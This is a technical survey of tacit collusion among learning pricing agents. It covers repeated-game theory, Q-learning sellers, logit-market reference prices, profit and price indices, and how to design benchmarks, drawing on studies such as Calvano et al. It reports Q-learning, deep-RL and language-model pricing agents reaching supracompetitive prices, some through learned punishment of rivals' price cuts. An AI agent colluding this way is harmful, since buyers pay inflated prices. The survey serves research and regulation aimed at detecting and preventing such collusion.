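# Benchmarks and frameworks for evaluating collusive behaviour in multi-agent learning systems

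## What tacit collusion between learning agents is

Tacit collusion occurs when competing sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Economists have long studied it among human managers, and a newer concern is pricing software. Many firms let programs set their prices, and some of these programs learn by trying out prices and shifting towards the ones that earned more. In simulated markets, two such programs often end up charging more than the competitive price, although nobody instructed them to cooperate. Researchers disagree about when this is collusion, and the disagreement involves some fairly simple game theory.

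### Two sellers who reprice every day

Suppose two online bookshops, A and B, have the same stock, and each sets either a low or a high price every morning. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) uses the following profits for such a market, with shop A's profit first in each pair.

| | B prices low | B prices high |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices low** | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
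| **A prices high** | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

If both shops price high, each earns 4 for the day. A shop that prices low while its rival prices high draws customers away from the rival and earns 6. If the rival prices low, pricing high earns 1 and pricing low earns 2. The low price earns more whatever the rival does, so two shops that competed for a single day would both choose it.

That low price is the Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. It is the competitive reference point, but it can be above cost because sellers often have some market power of their own. The high price is the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. Economists call any price above the Nash price supracompetitive, whatever the cause.

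Repetition changes the calculation. In a repeated game the same sellers meet round after round, and each can make today's price depend on earlier ones. Suppose both shops follow this rule: price high as long as both have always done so, and after any cut price low forever. A shop that cuts now earns 6 once and 2 on every later day, where it could have had 4 every day. Whether the cut pays depends on the discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Keeping the high price pays if

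$$\frac{4}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 6 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which works out to $\delta \geq 1/2$.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the same threshold for two sellers with identical products and costs. A seller who colludes gets half the collusive profit in every round, while one who undercuts slightly gets all of it once and nothing afterwards. With $n$ sellers, each gets $1/n$ of the profit and the threshold rises to $1 - 1/n$, which is two thirds for three sellers and three quarters for four. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that collusion is also harder with more firms in laboratory experiments, as the theory predicts.

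A discount factor of 1/2 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 per cent per round. Shops that reprice every day discount tomorrow's profit by almost nothing, so impatience is unlikely to stop them from colluding. Coordination is harder. According to results known as folk theorems, sufficiently patient sellers can sustain almost any prices that give each of them at least its competitive profit. Pricing low every day is also an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no seller gains by deviating alone. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory is little help in predicting which equilibrium an industry will reach, which is a major reason to use simulation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) treats pricing algorithms as a way of selecting one equilibrium from the many.

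### What a threat has to do

The shops' rule is an example of a reward-punishment scheme, a strategy that keeps prices high and punishes deviations so that they are unprofitable. Pricing high unconditionally would not work, because the rival could undercut at no risk. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, retaliation is effective only if the loss it inflicts outweighs the gain from cheating and the other sellers find it in their own interest to retaliate once someone has cheated.

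The first condition is easy to miss. Harrington also describes a milder rule, under which both sellers price low for one round after a cut and then return to the high price. With the profits in the table, this punishment is slightly too weak to deter a cut. The seller who cuts gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in the next, so cutting is worthwhile if the seller discounts future profits at all. Two sellers could therefore react visibly to every cut and still have a reason to cheat.

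A reaction to a price cut may also be ordinary competition, since sellers in competitive markets routinely respond with cuts of their own because that is the most profitable response. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, therefore distinguishes this from costly punishment, in which the punisher gives up short-term profit to hurt the deviator. He regards only costly punishment as strong evidence of an attempt to collude, but accepts that reactions that sacrifice no profit can sometimes be enough to keep prices high.

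The sellers can do all of this without communicating. In explicit collusion they communicate about a joint strategy, as members of a cartel do, whereas in tacit collusion each adapts to the other's behaviour and they arrive at the strategy separately. The same incentives keep the price high in both cases.

### Two definitions of collusion

Under an outcome-based definition, sellers collude if their prices are well above the Nash price. This gap is easy to measure, and it tracks the harm to buyers.

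The other approach defines collusion by the firms' strategy. For Harrington, collusion is the use of reward-punishment schemes, and high prices are only the result. He notes that firms could also get high prices by lobbying the government for a price floor, which nobody would call collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues take the same view in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), whose simulations set the pattern for much of the later work. They also argue, on practical grounds, that high prices caused by a program's gross failure to optimise should worry regulators less, because a firm would probably soon discard such a program. Researchers often call this case spurious collusion, since the sellers have only failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable.

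*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) combines these definitions. For collusion, it requires a strategy with a planned path of play and a separate punishment path for each player who might deviate, and a third party, such as the buyers, must end up worse off than under Nash play.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in its model, prices can be high without threats or mistakes by either seller. This contradicts the intuition behind the strategy definition, that high prices require one or the other. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, a learning rule under which, looking back, no single fixed price would have earned noticeably more on average. The other draws its price each round from a fixed distribution and ignores its rival, so it cannot threaten anyone. For a somewhat stricter class of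 learning rules, there is a pair of this kind in which neither seller gains by switching to any other algorithm, and prices are still near the monopoly level. The model assumes that buyers purchase the same total quantity at any permitted price, which favours sellers.

Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, does not consider this collusion. "Collusion is a two-way thing," he told Quanta Magazine in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, arguing that a single player must be able to opt out of it. Even if he is right, buyers still pay the high price. This market would pass a test based only on threats, and prices alone would not distinguish it from a cartel.

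### How the sellers learn

Much of the simulation work uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. A Q-learning seller keeps a table in which each row is a state, usually the prices that all sellers charged in the last round, and each column is an action, a price the seller could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state. Each bookshop's table would have four states and two prices, so eight cells. Calvano and colleagues gave two sellers 15 prices each, which makes 225 states and 3,375 cells per seller.

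In each round the seller finds the row for the current state and normally charges the price with the highest entry. It then collects a profit $\pi$, observes the new state $s'$, and revises the one cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the old state and $a$ is the price charged. The bracket contains the current profit plus the discounted highest value in the next state's row. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward this sum.

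The bookshop profits can illustrate how a punishment gets into the table, using $\delta = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.15$ as in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues. Earning 4 in every round is worth 80, and earning 2 in every round is worth 40. Suppose both cells in the row "both priced high" stand at 80, and shop A tries the low price. It earns 6, but its rival retaliates, and the best cell in A's next row stands at 40. The revised entry for the low price is $0.85 \times 80 + 0.15 \times (6 + 0.95 \times 40) = 74.6$. The entry for the high price stays at 80, so A goes back to pricing high, even though nobody programmed a punishment.

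A seller that always chose the highest entry would learn little about the other prices, so the programmer makes it pick a price at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Calvano and colleagues reduce this exploration over time, with $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$. In their main experiment $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, so the probability of exploring falls to one half after about 173,000 rounds and to about 2 per cent after a million.

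Under known conditions, Q-learning converges to the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment. That guarantee no longer holds with a second learner, because the profit from a given price then depends on the rival's pricing rule, and the rival keeps revising that rule and experimenting. The same price in the same state may therefore earn a high profit in round 1,000 and a low one in round 100,000. The two learners may never settle on stable pricing rules, and if they do, neither rule is necessarily the best reply to the other, which researchers can check only after the learners have run.

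Other kinds of seller also appear in the literature:

- A deep reinforcement learner replaces the table with a neural network, which lets it handle continuous prices and far more states.
- A bandit algorithm keeps one running estimate per price and, in its basic form, no record of what the rival did, so it cannot punish. Such algorithms have reached supracompetitive prices all the same, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) points out.
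- A language-model seller is a general text model that receives instructions and the price history in words and replies with a price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) looks for reward-punishment behaviour in these too.

### The profit index

To compare results across markets, researchers put profits on a common scale. Calvano and colleagues use

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}},$$

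where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller once learning has settled, $\pi^{N}$ the profit at the Nash price and $\pi^{M}$ the profit at the monopoly price. This profit index is 0 for competition and 1 for full collusion. Bookshops that averaged 3.5 a day would score $(3.5-2)/(4-2) = 0.75$. A price index applies the same ratio to prices. Either one measures the outcome only: two sellers who deter each other with threats and two who never discovered the profitable cut can have identical scores.

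### Why the law makes the test matter

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits what courts now read as agreements to limit competition, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty likewise prohibits agreements and "concerted practices". American courts nearly always want some evidence of communication. As Harrington summarizes it, collusion itself is legal, and only certain ways of reaching it are illegal. Judges have defended this approach on practical grounds. Stephen Breyer, for example, asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

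Recent cases fit the old pattern because they concern sellers' use of shared pricing software. In July 2026, a US appeals court found a price-fixing claim against Atlantic City casino hotels plausible (何, 2026, *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*). The guests who sued allege that the hotels fed private data into the same pricing software and followed its recommendations up to nine times in ten. Since January 2026, California has restricted "common pricing algorithms", which the statute defines as tools that two or more persons use and that draw on competitor data (Mondaq, *Enforcers' Intensifying Focus On Algorithmic Pricing Tools*).

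Harrington concludes that two firms would not violate Section 1 if they independently bought separate learning programs, each with access only to public prices, since no manager would have agreed to anything or foreseen the result. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) examines a similar gap in Article 101.

Harrington proposes prohibiting certain pricing algorithms outright. An expert can examine a program, or feed it price histories and record how it responds, whereas a court cannot observe a manager's thoughts. Learned pricing rules have to be tested this way because reading their code reveals little. Harrington would judge a prohibition by a likelihood ratio: the probability that it catches a collusive algorithm, divided by the probability that it catches a competitive one. Estimating either probability requires algorithms whose behaviour researchers already understand, which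 a good benchmark could supply.

### Three questions for a benchmark

**Are prices high?** The profit index and the price index answer this, provided the researcher has calculated the Nash and monopoly prices correctly.

How worrying high prices are, and what to do about them, depends on what keeps them high. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that spurious collusion between learners without memory is very sensitive to whether sellers update their prices at the same time, and so is unlikely in many markets. Reward-punishment schemes are much more robust when each seller can see its rival's current price. To counter these schemes, the paper recommends that regulators target the information available to the algorithms.

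Two programs that learn to collude while training together may not do so with other players, because they have had a very long time to adapt to each other. In a real market, a firm cannot choose its rival. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study a theoretical market in which AI agents sustain high prices, and then let a person take over one seller's pricing using a no-regret strategy. One such defection can be enough to destabilise the collusion and bring prices down.

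## Designing the market game and its reference points

Both indices depend on a Nash price and a monopoly price, which a researcher must calculate from the rules of the simulated market. Most studies use the same market, which Calvano and colleagues took from empirical work on competition between differentiated products. Later studies tested other kinds of seller in it, including language models, and usually kept its parameter values.

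### The logit market

Each of $n$ firms sells one product, and all of them set their prices at the same moment in every round. Seller $i$ then sells the quantity

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

and earns the profit $\pi_i = (p_i - c)\,q_i$.

This is logit demand. Each product has an attraction, $e^{(a-p)/\mu}$, that shrinks as its price rises, and a seller's share of the buyers is its own attraction divided by the sum of all attractions. The last term in the denominator is the outside option, which stands for buying from none of these sellers. The usual values are:

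- Quality, $a = 2$. A better product attracts more buyers at the same price.
- Cost per unit, $c = 1$.
- Differentiation, $\mu = 0.25$. When $\mu$ is close to 0 the products are near-perfect substitutes, and a slightly lower price wins almost everyone. When it is large, many buyers stay with their preferred product even if it costs more.
- The outside option, $a_0 = 0$. A higher value means that more people buy nothing.

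If two sellers both charge 1.80, each product has an attraction of $e^{0.8} = 2.23$. Each seller gets $2.23/(2.23 + 2.23 + 1) = 0.408$ of the buyers, and the remaining 18 per cent buy nothing. Each seller earns $0.80 \times 0.408 = 0.327$.

### Finding the Nash and monopoly prices

A seller who raises its price earns more on each unit and loses some buyers. With logit demand, these two effects cancel out for a single seller when

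$$p^N - c = \frac{\mu}{1-q}.$$

Here $1-q$ is the share of people who do not buy from this seller. If all sellers raise their prices together, they lose buyers only to the outside option, so the condition for the monopoly price has the share who buy nothing at all in the denominator:

$$p^M - c = \frac{\mu}{1-nq}.$$

Because $q$ depends on the price, a computer has to solve both equations numerically. *Who Leads and Who Collects* finds the Nash price by iterated best response, repeatedly replacing each seller's price with the most profitable reply to the others' prices until the prices stop changing. In the two-seller market, the best reply to a rival's price of 1.925 is 1.662, and the best reply to 1.662 is 1.555. The next replies are 1.508 and 1.488, and the sequence settles at 1.473. The paper finds the monopoly price by searching for the common price that gives the highest joint profit.

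| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Nash profit, each | Monopoly profit, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.2229 | 0.3375 |
| 4 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 0.0815 | 0.2011 |

Adding sellers lowers the Nash price and raises the monopoly price. At the Nash price, each seller has about 0.25 of the buyers when there are four sellers, compared with 0.47 when there are two. A price cut therefore loses revenue on fewer existing customers, so each seller prices lower. The monopoly price rises because, at any given price, more people find something they like among four products, so a joint price increase drives fewer of them away.

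The Nash price for two sellers is 47 per cent above cost, so even competing sellers charge well above cost. This matters for some of the indices below.

The bookshop calculation from the previous section also applies here. When both sellers charge the monopoly price, one that cuts to 1.66 raises its profit for that round from 0.337 to 0.411. A permanent return to the Nash price deters this cut if the discount factor is at least about 0.4, a threshold Calvano and colleagues also report. Their sellers have a discount factor of 0.95. The gain from cutting is larger with four sellers. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, a seller that cuts to 1.50 while its three rivals stay at the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's profit falls to 0.08.

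### Two indices for the same prices

The two sellers at 1.80 have a profit index of

$$\frac{0.3266 - 0.2229}{0.3375 - 0.2229} \approx 0.90$$

and a price index of

$$\frac{1.80 - 1.473}{1.925 - 1.473} \approx 0.72.$$

Both numbers are correct. Profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens near the monopoly price, so sellers can earn most of the collusive profit at prices well below the monopoly price. The following values are for two sellers who charge the same price.

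| Common price | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 1.925 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.10 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 2.35 | 1.94 | 0.00 |

Readers who overlook this can easily see a disagreement where there is none. Calvano and colleagues report an average of 0.85 in their main experiment, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, which replicates it with 1,024 pairs of sellers, reports 0.668. The first figure is a profit index and the second a price index. Two sellers who both charge 1.77 would score about 0.85 on the one and 0.65 on the other, so the replication was actually quite close. (The conversion is exact only if both sellers charge one constant price. It is a rough guide when they charge different prices or move in cycles.)

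The last two rows of the table show a more serious problem with the profit index. Above the monopoly price, so many buyers leave for the outside option that profit falls. A pair at 2.10 therefore has the same index as a pair at 1.74. A pair at 2.35 earns exactly the competitive profit, although its customers pay 60 per cent more than they would under competition. At still higher prices, the index is negative.

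In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, prices in markets with four copies of the language model GPT-5 nano drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. These markets captured none of the monopoly profit, so they would look competitive on the profit index alone. The study therefore also reports the price index and assigns each run a category that separates competitive pricing from overshooting. Any benchmark should do the same, since the profit index alone can rank the market that is worst for buyers as the most competitive.

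A score also depends on the number of sellers. If four sellers rather than two charge 1.80, the profit index is 0.82 and the price index is 0.65, although buyers pay the same price. A drop in the index between a two-seller and a four-seller market therefore partly reflects a change in the reference points, so benchmark reports should also give the average price.

### What the price grid does

Table-based Q-learning needs a finite list of prices. Calvano and colleagues use 15 equally spaced prices. The lowest is below the Nash price and the highest is above the monopoly price, each by 10 per cent of the gap between those two prices. The list runs from 1.43 to 1.97 in steps of about 0.039.

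Neither reference price is on the 15-price grid. The grid prices closest to the Nash price of 1.473 are 1.466 and 1.505. The profit index is about −2 per cent if both sellers choose the lower price and about 12 per cent if both choose the higher one. Both pairs are Nash equilibria of the one-shot game on this grid, because either seller would earn less by moving alone to another grid price. Sellers that are not colluding can therefore score about 12 per cent, so small positive scores on this grid are not evidence of collusion.

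Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, also use 15 prices but avoid this problem by extending the range past each reference price by 20 per cent of the distance between the two. The step is then exactly one tenth of that distance, so both reference prices are on the grid.

The range of allowed prices also matters. Sellers cannot price at cost on the original grid, and its midpoint is 1.70, so sellers who price at random already average 0.50 on the price index. When Calvano and colleagues extended the grid downwards only, to just below cost, the profit index fell but stayed above 0.60. They interpret the drop as a sign that the outcome depends on the history of play. Language-model sellers usually have a much wider range of prices. Those in *Who Leads and Who Collects* may charge anything between 0 and 5.

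The number of prices has the largest effect. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* kept the price range fixed and the training time at 2 million rounds, and trained 1,024 pairs of sellers on each of four price grids. Each round updates one cell in each seller's table, so the average number of updates per cell is 2 million divided by the number of cells.

| Prices on the grid | Cells per seller | Average updates per cell | Mean price index |
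|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The index falls by almost two thirds, but the third column shows that the sellers were not equally well trained. With 200 prices, they cannot have visited more than a quarter of their cells even once, so the experiment compares well-trained sellers with barely trained ones. The study attributes the decline to the same amount of exploration being spread over many more situations. The decline is therefore weak evidence that collusion is mostly a product of coarse grids.

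The remaining 0.23 may not be weak collusion either. A seller whose rival picks prices at random from this range does best by charging about 1.58, which is 0.23 on the price index. Sellers who had learned little beyond early random exploration would all end up near that price. This would also explain why pairs differ so little on the fine grids, where the standard deviation is below 0.003, compared with 0.13 on the coarse one.

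Calvano and colleagues got a much higher figure with 100 prices, a profit index of 0.70. Part of the gap is due to the choice of index, as a profit index of 0.70 corresponds to a price index of about 0.50. Differences in training probably explain most of the rest. They let each run continue until neither seller's pricing rule had changed for 100,000 rounds, although they kept the small grid's exploration schedule and note that the larger table would need more exploration. A fair test of grid size would scale exploration and training with the size of the table, which neither study did.

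### Markets with other rules

A result that holds only in the logit market would be of limited use to a regulator, and some researchers have changed the market's rules more thoroughly. Each change makes the game more realistic but also tends to make the reference prices harder to find, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) has two sellers take turns setting prices, so each price stands for two rounds and the rival sees it before responding. The products are identical and cost nothing to make. The seller with the lower price serves the whole market, which buys $1-p$ units at price $p$, and the sellers split the market if their prices are equal. (First-price procurement, where the lowest bidder wins the entire contract, has the same all-or-nothing demand.) When both sellers charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 per round.

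Klein calls the competitive reference "not trivial". In a single round, sellers of identical products would price at cost or one step above it. When sellers take turns setting prices, patient ones can earn more than they would by staying there. Theory predicts either a stable price or an Edgeworth cycle, in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. Klein uses the most competitive of these cycles as the zero point. If the price range from 0 to 1 has six intervals, the market price in this cycle falls from 3/6 to 2/6, 1/6 and 0, then stays at 0 for one more round while one seller resets its price. Each seller's profit averages 0.0611 per round.

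Klein calls this the more conservative choice because it sets a higher profit benchmark than pricing at cost. On such a coarse grid, though, two sellers who stay one step above cost earn 0.0694 each, which is more than they earn in the cycle. With many prices, the order reverses, as profit from the cycle approaches 0.0833 and profit from staying one step above cost approaches zero. The profit level that counts as "supracompetitive" therefore also depends on the grid.

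Klein counts a run as a collusive equilibrium only if profits exceed the benchmark and each seller's rule is a best response to the other's. With six intervals, 667 of 1,000 runs met both conditions, 241 of them at the monopoly price. With 24 intervals, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Average profits alone would not have shown this change, because they were still above the benchmark. The sellers had settled into price cycles in which the same seller always made the costly jump back up and the other benefited.

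### Limited stock and a final date

Friedrich and colleagues model markets such as air travel, in which each seller has a fixed number of seats that become worthless after a set date. They keep the logit demand and its usual parameters, scale the market to 1,000 potential buyers per round, and give each of two sellers enough seats to sell 440 in each of 20 rounds.

This seat limit raises the Nash price from 1.473 to 1.693. At 1.473, each airline would sell about 471 seats a round, which is more than it has, and an airline that will sell out anyway has no reason to undercut. The monopoly price stays at 1.925 because each airline would sell only 365 seats at that price, which is within the limit.

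If a researcher ignored the seat limit and used the ordinary reference prices, two fully competitive airlines charging 1.693 would have a price index of 0.49 and a profit index of about 0.7, which most readers would take for substantial collusion. If the limit were as tight as 365 seats, the two reference prices would be equal and calculating the index would require dividing by zero. Friedrich and colleagues chose a limit of 440 seats partly to keep the two prices apart.

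The usual equations for the monopoly and Nash prices do not work when stock can run out. Friedrich and colleagues instead find the monopoly price by having an imaginary central planner set all prices to maximise total profit. For the Nash price, they assume each seller commits to all 20 prices before the first round, and they search numerically for two price lists that are best responses to each other. They prove that the resulting prices are also an equilibrium of the original game. However, the standard proofs of a unique equilibrium no longer apply, so the zero point of their index is a competitive outcome but may not be the only one.

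They also average the two sellers' results differently. Suppose one pair of sellers has profit indices of 0.1 and 0.1, and another has −0.1 and 0.3. The ordinary average is 0.1 for both, though the second pair hardly looks like a successful arrangement. Their formula takes the square root of each index (keeping its sign), averages the roots and squares the result. The first pair still scores 0.1, but the second scores only about 0.01. This is reasonable, but it makes their scores comparable with an ordinary profit index only when the sellers earn similar amounts.

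On this scale, pairs of sellers trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common deep reinforcement learning method, averaged 0.43, and pairs of deep Q-networks, the neural-network version of Q-learning, averaged 0.23. Standard theory predicts competition in every round, because nobody can punish a price cut in the last round, which removes the threat of punishment in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The deep Q-networks moved towards this prediction only near the end, raising their prices gradually during the 20 rounds and cutting them shortly before the last one.

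Friedrich and colleagues also forced one seller to deviate, and they interpret the reaction as reward and punishment. But the reaction was small, and the deviating seller broke even over the whole sale period, so there was little deterrence.

### When there is no Nash price to find

Paudel and Das (2024), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion in Deep Reinforcement Learning Guided Price Competition*, simulate two charging hubs for electric vehicles at a road intersection in Tampa, Florida. Each hub has 150 fast chargers and a battery. The hubs buy electricity a day ahead or at the current market price, and drivers go to the cheapest hub with a free charger. Traffic counts and electricity prices come from real data, so this is in many ways the most realistic market discussed here.

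It also has the weakest reference points. When sellers of identical products can run out of capacity, there may be no stable set of prices. At a low price, a seller gains by raising its price and serving the customers its rival lacks the capacity to serve, and at a high price it gains by undercutting. Economists have known this since Edgeworth. Equilibria in which sellers randomise their prices exist under certain assumptions, but Paudel and Das argue that their market does not meet them. They set the zero of their index at the profit the hubs would make by selling at cost.

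This makes a large difference in the logit market. Selling at cost yields no profit there, so two sellers at the ordinary Nash price would score $0.2229/0.3375 = 0.66$ on such an index without any collusion. The charging hubs' median scores range from 0.18 to 0.45, depending on the learning algorithms and neural networks. Paudel and Das describe these scores as low to moderate collusion, but competition between two hubs that are sometimes full could equally produce them on this index.

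The monopoly profit, at the upper end of the scale, is uncertain as well. In the simulation, drivers may leave without charging if the only available hub is much more expensive than the full one. They compare the hubs only with each other, so nobody would leave if both raised their prices together. The monopoly profit must then depend largely on the price ceiling, which the study sets at twice the lower of the two wholesale electricity prices. With a higher ceiling, the same hub prices would probably produce a lower score.

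Comparisons within the study are safer because they share the same reference points. Hubs that used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can pick any price in the range and explores more widely, charged more than hubs that used deep Q-networks. The median index rose from 0.45 to 0.6 when drivers could no longer leave. Less price-sensitive demand could plausibly explain this rise, and would produce it even if the sellers did not collude.

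Without a calculated Nash price, an index can still rank treatments within one market, but its absolute value means little. It should not be reported next to scores from the logit market as if 0.45 meant the same in both. Where an exact solution is infeasible, a researcher could at least train one seller against rivals with fixed prices, repeat this for each seller in turn, and check whether prices settle or keep cycling. If they cycle, the average profit over a cycle is a better zero point for the index than the profit from pricing at cost. Klein's benchmark is a precedent for this.

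### What a benchmark should vary

The logit market with two sellers should stay as the common starting point, if only because so many results are based on it. The grid and the permitted price range are the first things to vary. The programmer chooses both, and neither is a feature of any real market, so a result that disappears when they change deserves little weight.

The number of sellers and the training time need to be chosen together. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. But the Q-table also grew from 3,375 cells with two sellers to more than 750,000 with four, while the exploration schedule stayed the same. When they increased exploration for three sellers to partly compensate, the index rose to almost 0.75, so about half of the apparent effect of the third seller came from insufficient learning. A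 benchmark that adds sellers without adding training will overstate how much more dangerous concentrated markets are than others.

Product differentiation seems to matter less. Even with perfect substitutes, the profit index was above 0.77, so two or three values of $\mu$ are probably enough.

Demand and entry deserve more attention. Calvano and colleagues let the outside option vary at random between rounds, and sellers had to set their prices before observing it. Moderate variation lowered the profit index to 0.80 and stronger variation to 0.70. The index fell furthest, to below 0.60, when another seller entered and left the market at random. In that setting, fewer than one run in ten ended in an equilibrium, and a price cut was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. They changed these features one at a time, but real markets have several at once, so a benchmark should include at least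 one market that combines them.

The set should also include a market with a capacity limit whose Nash price is known. This market tests whether an evaluation can recognise when high prices are competitive, which the plain logit market does not test.

The benchmark should publish the program that calculates each market's reference prices and store its output with each run, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* does. Anyone who later finds a mistake in a Nash price can then correct the scores without retraining the sellers.

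## What simulations of learning sellers have found

Most simulations of learning sellers either copy or contest an experiment that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. In that experiment, simple Q-learning sellers usually reached high prices and then had little to gain from cutting them. Later studies with other learning algorithms often found much lower prices. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the algorithms, but much of it comes from how the experiments were designed.

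### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues simulated the two-seller logit market with 15 prices per seller and a memory of one round. A single choice of learning rate and exploration schedule could produce a striking result by luck, so they tested a grid of 100 values of the learning rate $\alpha$ between 0.025 and 0.25, and 100 values of $\beta$, the speed at which exploration fades, up to $2 \times 10^{-5}$. They simulated each of the 10,000 combinations 1,000 times.

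At the fast end of this grid, a seller visits each cell of its table only about four times through random exploration. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the arbitrary starting value still makes up $0.75^4$, or 32 per cent, of the entry after four visits. At the slow end, the seller visits each cell about 450 times through random exploration.

A run ended once neither seller's pricing rule had changed for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all runs met this condition before the cut-off of one billion rounds. The test is slightly weaker than it looks because, once exploration has faded, the sellers keep returning to the same few of the 225 states, and their rules cannot change for the states they no longer visit.

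The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the grid. It tended to be highest when sellers explored a lot and revised their estimates slowly. In the main experiment ($\alpha = 0.15$, $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$), each cell gets about 20 random visits, and the index averaged 0.849, with a standard deviation of 0.112 across runs. The runs ended in different ways:

| Final pattern | Share of runs | Average profit index | Share at a Nash equilibrium |
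|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller keeps one price | 64% | 0.860 | 67% |
| Prices repeat every two rounds | 24% | 0.846 | 29% |
| Longer cycle | 12% | 0.793 | 2.5% |
| All runs | 100% | 0.849 | 50.5% |

Only 28 per cent of runs ended with both sellers at the same constant price, although the sellers were identical at the start. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the two-round cycles may move around a price that is not on the grid. The longer cycles look more like failed coordination.

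### Could either seller have done better?

The last column of the table comes from a check that many later studies omit. After each run, Calvano and colleagues held one seller's learned pricing rule fixed, which gave the other seller a stable environment. They could then calculate the true value of every price in every state and compare the other seller's learned rule with the best possible one. They did this for both sellers. A run counts as a Nash equilibrium "on path" if neither seller could do better in the states that the pair visits.

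About half of the runs passed, and the others failed narrowly. The average best-response gain over all runs was 0.2 per cent of discounted profit, which implies about 0.4 per cent in the runs that failed. For comparison, if one seller always charged 1.80, its rival could earn 11 per cent more in every round by cutting its price from 1.80 to about 1.61. The trained sellers clearly had no lasting opportunity of this kind left to exploit.

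The percentages make the sellers' strategies look slightly closer to optimal than they are, because a small best-response gain can hide an occasional profitable price cut. With a discount factor of 0.95, a single round accounts for only 5 per cent of discounted profit, so one unpunished cut from 1.80 would add less than 0.6 per cent.

Equilibrium runs were no more competitive than the rest. Their average profit index was 0.854, compared with about 0.844 for the runs that failed the check. This is strong evidence against spurious collusion. If two sellers charge well above the Nash price and neither could gain from any other pricing rule, the rival's reaction must be what makes a price cut unprofitable. (Calvano and colleagues also forced sellers to cut their prices, and the rivals did retaliate.)

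Almost no run passed a stricter test, which requires each seller's rule to be a best response in all 225 states, including those the pair never visits. A seller that carries out a punishment may therefore be acting against its own interest, but the average loss over all states was only 1.8 per cent.

Markets with three and four sellers scored lower (0.64 and 0.56), partly because the sellers explored too little. With more exploration and a lower learning rate, three sellers earned more and reached an equilibrium more often. This is further evidence against spurious collusion, since better learning should have lowered prices if the sellers had been making mistakes. Punishments in these larger markets lasted longer and were generally harsher than with two sellers.

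### Control conditions

Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak as a warning. In that study, Q-learning sellers that chose quantities instead of prices restricted output, which raises prices. They restricted it even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Collusion cannot be an equilibrium under those conditions, so the sellers had probably failed to learn.

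Calvano and colleagues therefore put their own sellers in two situations where competitive pricing is the only equilibrium:

- **No memory.** A seller that does not know the last round's prices cannot punish a cut. The profit index was only slightly above the 12 per cent that competitive sellers can score on this grid.
- **Little or no weight on the future.** A seller that ignores future profits has no reason to fear punishment. The index fell steadily as the discount factor fell, and reached 0.16 at $\delta = 0.35$, just below the threshold of about 0.4 for permanent punishment.

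Below $\delta = 0.35$ the index rose again slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues think the speed of learning causes this. In a settled table, new profits have a relative weight of $\alpha(1-\delta)$, which is 0.0075 at $\delta = 0.95$ and 0.15 at $\delta = 0$. The impatient seller's estimates so react 20 times as strongly to each new profit, including those it earns while its rival is experimenting.

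A benchmark needs such controls because they show what a learner scores when it cannot collude. If the score is low in the control but high in the main experiment, the high score is unlikely to come from the price grid or a general inability to find price cuts. If both scores are high, something other than a reward-punishment scheme is keeping prices up.

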